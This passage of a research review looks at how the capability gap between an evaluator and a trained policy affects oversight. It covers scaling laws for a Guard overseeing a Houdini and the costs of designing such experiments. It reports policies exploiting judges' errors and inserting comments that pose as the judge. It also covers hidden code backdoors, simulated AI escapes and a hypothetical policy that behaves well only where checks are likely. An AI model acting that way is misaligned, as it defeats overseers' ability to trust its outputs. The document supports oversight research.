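If two models were trained on the same number of tokens (words or parts of words), the ratio of their sizes equals the ratio of their training compute. Otherwise, size can be a misleading measure of the compute gap. Developers report about 18 trillion training tokens for Qwen2.5, 36 trillion for Qwen3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 4 trillion for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The OLMo judge in Wang's study was 15 times the size of the smaller policy but had only about three times its training compute.

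Task scores can go on the Elo scale that chess uses. The odds of solving a problem are the share solved divided by the share failed, and the policy's lead is:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(policy's odds / evaluator's odds)

On a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a problem, a policy that solves 61% of problems leads a judge that solves 58.5% by 18 points. This conversion is rough, and it understates the difference when a test mixes very easy and very hard problems.

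| Study | Evaluator and policy (or student) | Evaluator's compute relative to the policy's | Policy's lead on the task | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Smallest and largest GPT-4-family models | About 1/10,000,000 | Varies by dataset | Same as the task score |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 1/16 with equal tokens, 1/256 if tokens grow with size | Varies by dataset | Same as the task score |
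| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash-class model | Undisclosed | Below 0 at the start, 49 points at the peak (68 with debate) | Falls during training |
| Wang | Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.8 | 18 points | AUC 0.702 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 4 points | AUC 0.677 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 | Not measured | AUC 0.844 |
| Wang | OLMo 2 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3 | Not measured | AUC 0.829 |
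| Wang | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | Not measured | AUC 0.842 |
| Wang | Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16 | Not measured | AUC 0.885 |

The widest gaps come from studies with fixed labels, where the student cannot search for the evaluator's errors. In the reinforcement learning studies where task scores are available for both the policy and its judge, the policy never outscored the judge by more than about 70 points.

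Two models can also differ greatly in size but little in how well they judge. The Llama judge had more than twice the training compute of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge but was no better at telling the small policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how well candidate judges decided whether medical answers met each point of a rubric, using the majority verdict of three stronger models as the reference. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference on 92.1% of the points, and GPT-OSS-20B, a sixth of its size, on 90.4%. Qwen3-30B-A3B is larger than GPT-OSS-20B but agreed on only 61.9%, mainly because it credited points that the reference rejected. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that larger reward models gave only modest gains in policy training.

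Varying only the judge's size may therefore barely change how well it judges. To show how wide a gap they tested, researchers need to report the judge's task score and its accuracy on the policy's own answers.

### How wide does the gap need to be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled the success of oversight as a function of the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles and gets a separate Elo rating for each, E_G as Guard and E_H as Houdini:

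P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, a 36% chance when it is 100 points behind, and a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, which they measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose a curve that is flat at both ends. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all, so a slightly better model does no better. Above a second level, a model already plays as well as possible. Between the two levels, skill at the game rises linearly with general ability.

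A counting game illustrates the curve. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player can guarantee a win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. Engels and colleagues had language models write programs to play the game. The weakest models' programs played about equally badly. Among stronger models, performance improved with general ability, then leveled off once their programs used this winning strategy.

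They then had up to 14 models play four games closer to real oversight:

- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two models without seeing the source article. Stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge.
- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. Both sides improved with general ability, the villagers faster.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a working program and another inspects it. The attackers improved faster than the inspectors, but only because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.
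- In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a company, and a narrator model decides whether it succeeds. Stronger overseers did better, while stronger escapees did not.

Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate (where guessing gives 50%), 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These figures are extrapolations, because the models' Arena ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377. The estimates assume that the linear trends continue without flattening and that the number of intermediate overseers is optimal.

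The model is more useful for planning experiments than for its percentages. Suppose that at equal general ability the Guard's rating is h points higher than the Houdini's, and that both ratings rise by m points for each point of general ability. The two are then evenly matched when the Houdini's lead in general ability is:

break-even gap = h / m

On the capability reading of the evaluator's advantage, h = 0 because the overseer loses its edge as soon as the other model overtakes it. On the verification reading, h is positive because checking is easier. With h at 200 and m at 1, the Guard would still be ahead at a gap of 100 points, so an experiment that stopped there could not show where its advantage ends. If both models are on a flat part of their curves, widening the gap has no effect, which could easily be mistaken for robust oversight. An informative experiment needs evaluators that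 can do the task to some extent, policies with room to improve, and at least one gap wide enough for oversight to fail.

Engels and colleagues prompted their models to play these roles and did not train them to win, so their curves show the Guard's position before any optimization against it, which is only the starting point in RLHF. Arena votes also partly measure how much people like a model's answers. The 400 points of general ability are not directly comparable with the task leads in the table, but the formula gives some idea of how small those leads are. If h is 0, a 49-point lead in the game itself lowers the Guard's chance of winning only from 50% to 43%. With 50 games per pair, as in Wargames, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, as large as the drop.

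### How a small study could miss the change

Judges much weaker than the policy are often close to guessing. Wang rejected candidate judges with an AUC below 0.60, which ruled out Qwen2.5 0.5B for the larger policy (0.581) and Llama 3.2 1B for the smaller one. This screening makes sense because a judge that starts near chance has almost no advantage to lose, but it also removes some of the widest gaps. Training the judge on labeled answers can help. Gao and colleagues' 12-million-parameter reward model was 500 times smaller than their largest policy but still improved that policy for a while.

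A weak policy may also fail to find the judge's errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against judges that accept certain empty answers as correct. The policy almost never produced such answers by itself, and it did not exploit the judges in 300 training steps. When the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce these answers occasionally, reinforcement learning often made them common. A more capable policy that tries a wider range of answers might have found the same errors unaided. The policy's weakness matters less when the judge's errors are common, as with Wang's small policies, which fooled their judges with ordinary mistakes they were already making.

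Exploitation might also begin suddenly above some level of ability. Wang cites 2022 work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, with abrupt transitions, and notes that testing only two policy sizes cannot rule out such a threshold. Weak-to-strong gains may have thresholds too, since Yao and colleagues found that students beat their weak supervisors only after enough pretraining. With three or four policy sizes, researchers could see whether a change is steady or sudden within the range they test, but not what happens beyond it.

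Finally, there may be too few runs, since results vary a lot even with the same policy and judge. When Wang trained the larger policy against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, three of the four runs got halfway to fooling it completely after 51, 88 and 90 steps, and the fourth had not got that far after 150.

### What more runs would cost

To see how many pairings of policy and judge a study needs, take Wang's correlation of −0.30 between the capability gap and how deeply the policy fooled the judge. Statisticians convert a correlation r with Fisher's transformation, which makes its uncertainty easy to calculate:

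z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3)

With 12 pairings, the standard error, 1/√(n − 3), is 0.33. Halving it requires 39 pairings. The 95% interval around −0.30 would shrink from between −0.75 and 0.33 to between −0.56 and 0.02, which still just includes zero. If the true correlation is −0.30, a study needs about 85 pairings for an 80% chance of detecting it.

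Running more pairings of small models is cheap. Wang's whole project, including failed launches and extra checks, took about 67 hours on A100 graphics processors, or 5.6 hours per pairing. At that rate, 39 pairings would take about 218 hours. *Cheapest A100 rental per hour* (gpu-cost.pages.dev, 2026) lists June prices of $0.58 to $3.67 an hour for the 40-gigabyte version, which Wang used, so 39 pairings would cost between $126 and $800. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for the group of processors that includes the A100, at which 39 pairings would cost about $350 and 85 about $760.

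The formula assumes that pairings are independent, but pairings that share a policy or a judge are not, so the actual numbers are higher. The extra pairings also have to include more policies, because adding judges while keeping the same two policies would do little to separate the judge's lead from its accuracy.

Larger models make such studies expensive. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 for actual rentals and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, one run would cost about $1,600 to $2,000, and 39 pairings with one run each would cost about $62,000 to $79,000.

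### Why small studies may still be informative

Researchers can widen the gap without a much larger policy by weakening the evaluator. They can hide the source text, shorten the time for checking or stop a judge from reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and added a rebuttal to the debate, its accuracy started lower but declined at about the same rate as the normal judge's did in the ordinary debate. The weakened judge therefore seems to have gone through a similar process. However, debate helps a judge that lacks information much more than one that cannot follow the argument, so an experiment that only hides facts could make oversight look easier than it is.

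Weaker judges also seem to make the same kinds of mistakes as stronger ones. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 wrongly credited rubric points by cause. In 36% of cases the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement, in 35% it credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a claim that was related to the required one but different. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes made up nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. This makes it more plausible that results from weak judges apply to stronger ones. Still, the answers that fool one judge may not fool another. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, and the Llama judge was hardly more likely to accept them than to accept the wrong answers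 the policies had given before training.

The gap that matters in practice may also be modest. Kenton and colleagues argue that developers could plausibly use each generation of models to judge the next, so the judge would be only one generation behind. The formula from Engels and colleagues shows when splitting a gap into smaller steps helps. If the Guard's head start h is 400 points, m is 1 and the total gap is 400 points, a single step of oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With no head start, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and both smaller steps succeed only 6% of the time. Small gaps are therefore worth studying in their own right, but mainly if checking is easier than producing.

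Large students are also easier to obtain than they were in 2023, when Burns and colleagues relied on OpenAI's private models. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes fast-growing use of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, but also reports a 40% rise in H100 rental prices. Researchers can reduce the cost by training only a small set of added weights, as EleutherAI did with its student. They can also use best-of-N selection with a large open model, which requires no training but optimizes much less strongly against the judge.

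Researchers can also learn from a trend without reaching the point where oversight fails. If quality peaks earlier with each 100-point increase in the policy's lead over the evaluator, the gap between them matters, even if every policy in the study ends up better than it started. A flat trend with a narrow margin of error would be evidence that the gap matters little within the range tested. Extending either trend to superhuman models is much riskier because the relationship flattens at the extremes and may have thresholds.

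### An affordable crossed experiment

A useful experiment would pair every policy with every judge, so that each judge evaluates policies both weaker and stronger than itself. It could use five fixed judges and four policies from one open model family, with about 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two of the judges should be small models trained on labeled answers, so that they judge better than they solve problems. Otherwise, the most accurate judge would nearly always also be the most capable.

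The task could be competition mathematics, with problems hard enough that the largest policy initially solves fewer than 60% of them. If a judge solves 20% and a policy reaches 70%, the policy leads by 388 Elo points, more than five times the lead that Kenton and colleagues' debate-trained policy reached.

In one condition the judge would see the full solution, and in the other only the final answer, which it can hardly check without solving the problem itself. That makes 40 pairings, each run twice, for 80 runs. Each policy would also have four control runs, two that reward correct answers and two that give random rewards. The random rewards matter because models sometimes improve a good deal even when the reward is spurious, as Mahmoud and colleagues note. Four more runs per policy, with two of the judges, would use a KL penalty ten times as strong.

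This comes to 112 runs. Wang's runs that trained the larger policy with correct answers as the reward took about 1.4 A100-hours each. If compute grows in proportion to model size, and the new runs use twice as many steps and answers four times as long, the experiment would take about 2,900 A100-hours. That would cost around $4,600 at $1.60 an hour, or $10,700 at $3.67. Larger policies need several processors at once and some runs will fail, so a careful group might budget twice as much.

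For each run, researchers would record how far the policy had moved from its starting point when its true accuracy peaked. At regular intervals they would also measure the policy's lead and the judge's AUC on the policy's current answers. The table lists results that would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Evaluator advantage: capability reading | When judges start with equal accuracy, policies peak at about the same distance whether they are ahead of the judge or behind it |
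| Evaluator advantage: verification reading | Once a policy is ahead of its judge, seeing the full solution helps the judge no more than seeing only the final answer |
| Pretraining supplies the concepts | Random rewards bring no improvement, and gains with real judges rise steadily with the judges' accuracy |
| Training has been too gentle | At the same distance from the start, policies with accurate judges are still improving while those with inaccurate judges have become worse, and the stronger penalty does not prevent the decline |

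The capability reading is the hardest to test, because a judge's accuracy falls as the policy's answers improve. Researchers could choose judge-policy pairs with similar AUCs at the start, then check whether the AUC falls faster when the policy is further ahead of the judge. If it does, the policy's lead matters because it makes the judge less accurate.

### Beyond the reach of such experiments

All of this requires gold labels, and the tasks for which people most need oversight don't have them. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in subjective fields than in mathematics. Even in mathematics, their gold labels covered only the final answer, so a policy that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as correct.

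A panel of stronger models can stand in for gold labels, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, but it can miss the same errors as the judge used in training. They also tested a measure that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and researchers compare the probability it gives those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the policy has learned of what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. With the weak judges, it stopped improving partway through training, while the judges' own scores kept rising. Developers could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a problem that the rubric leaves out.

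Small experiments also don't include policies that can predict what an evaluator will notice and choose their answers accordingly. The closest example is the policy that Kenton and colleagues trained on the judge's verdicts alone. It learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or the critic, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. But it found this trick by trial and error, and anyone reading the answers could see the comments. A policy that understood its evaluators could give good answers wherever a check was likely and bad ones elsewhere, so the gold labels would show no decline. Kenton and colleagues did instruct a policy to give wrong answers, but they call this a relatively mild test and leave the study of models that have learned to deceive for future work.
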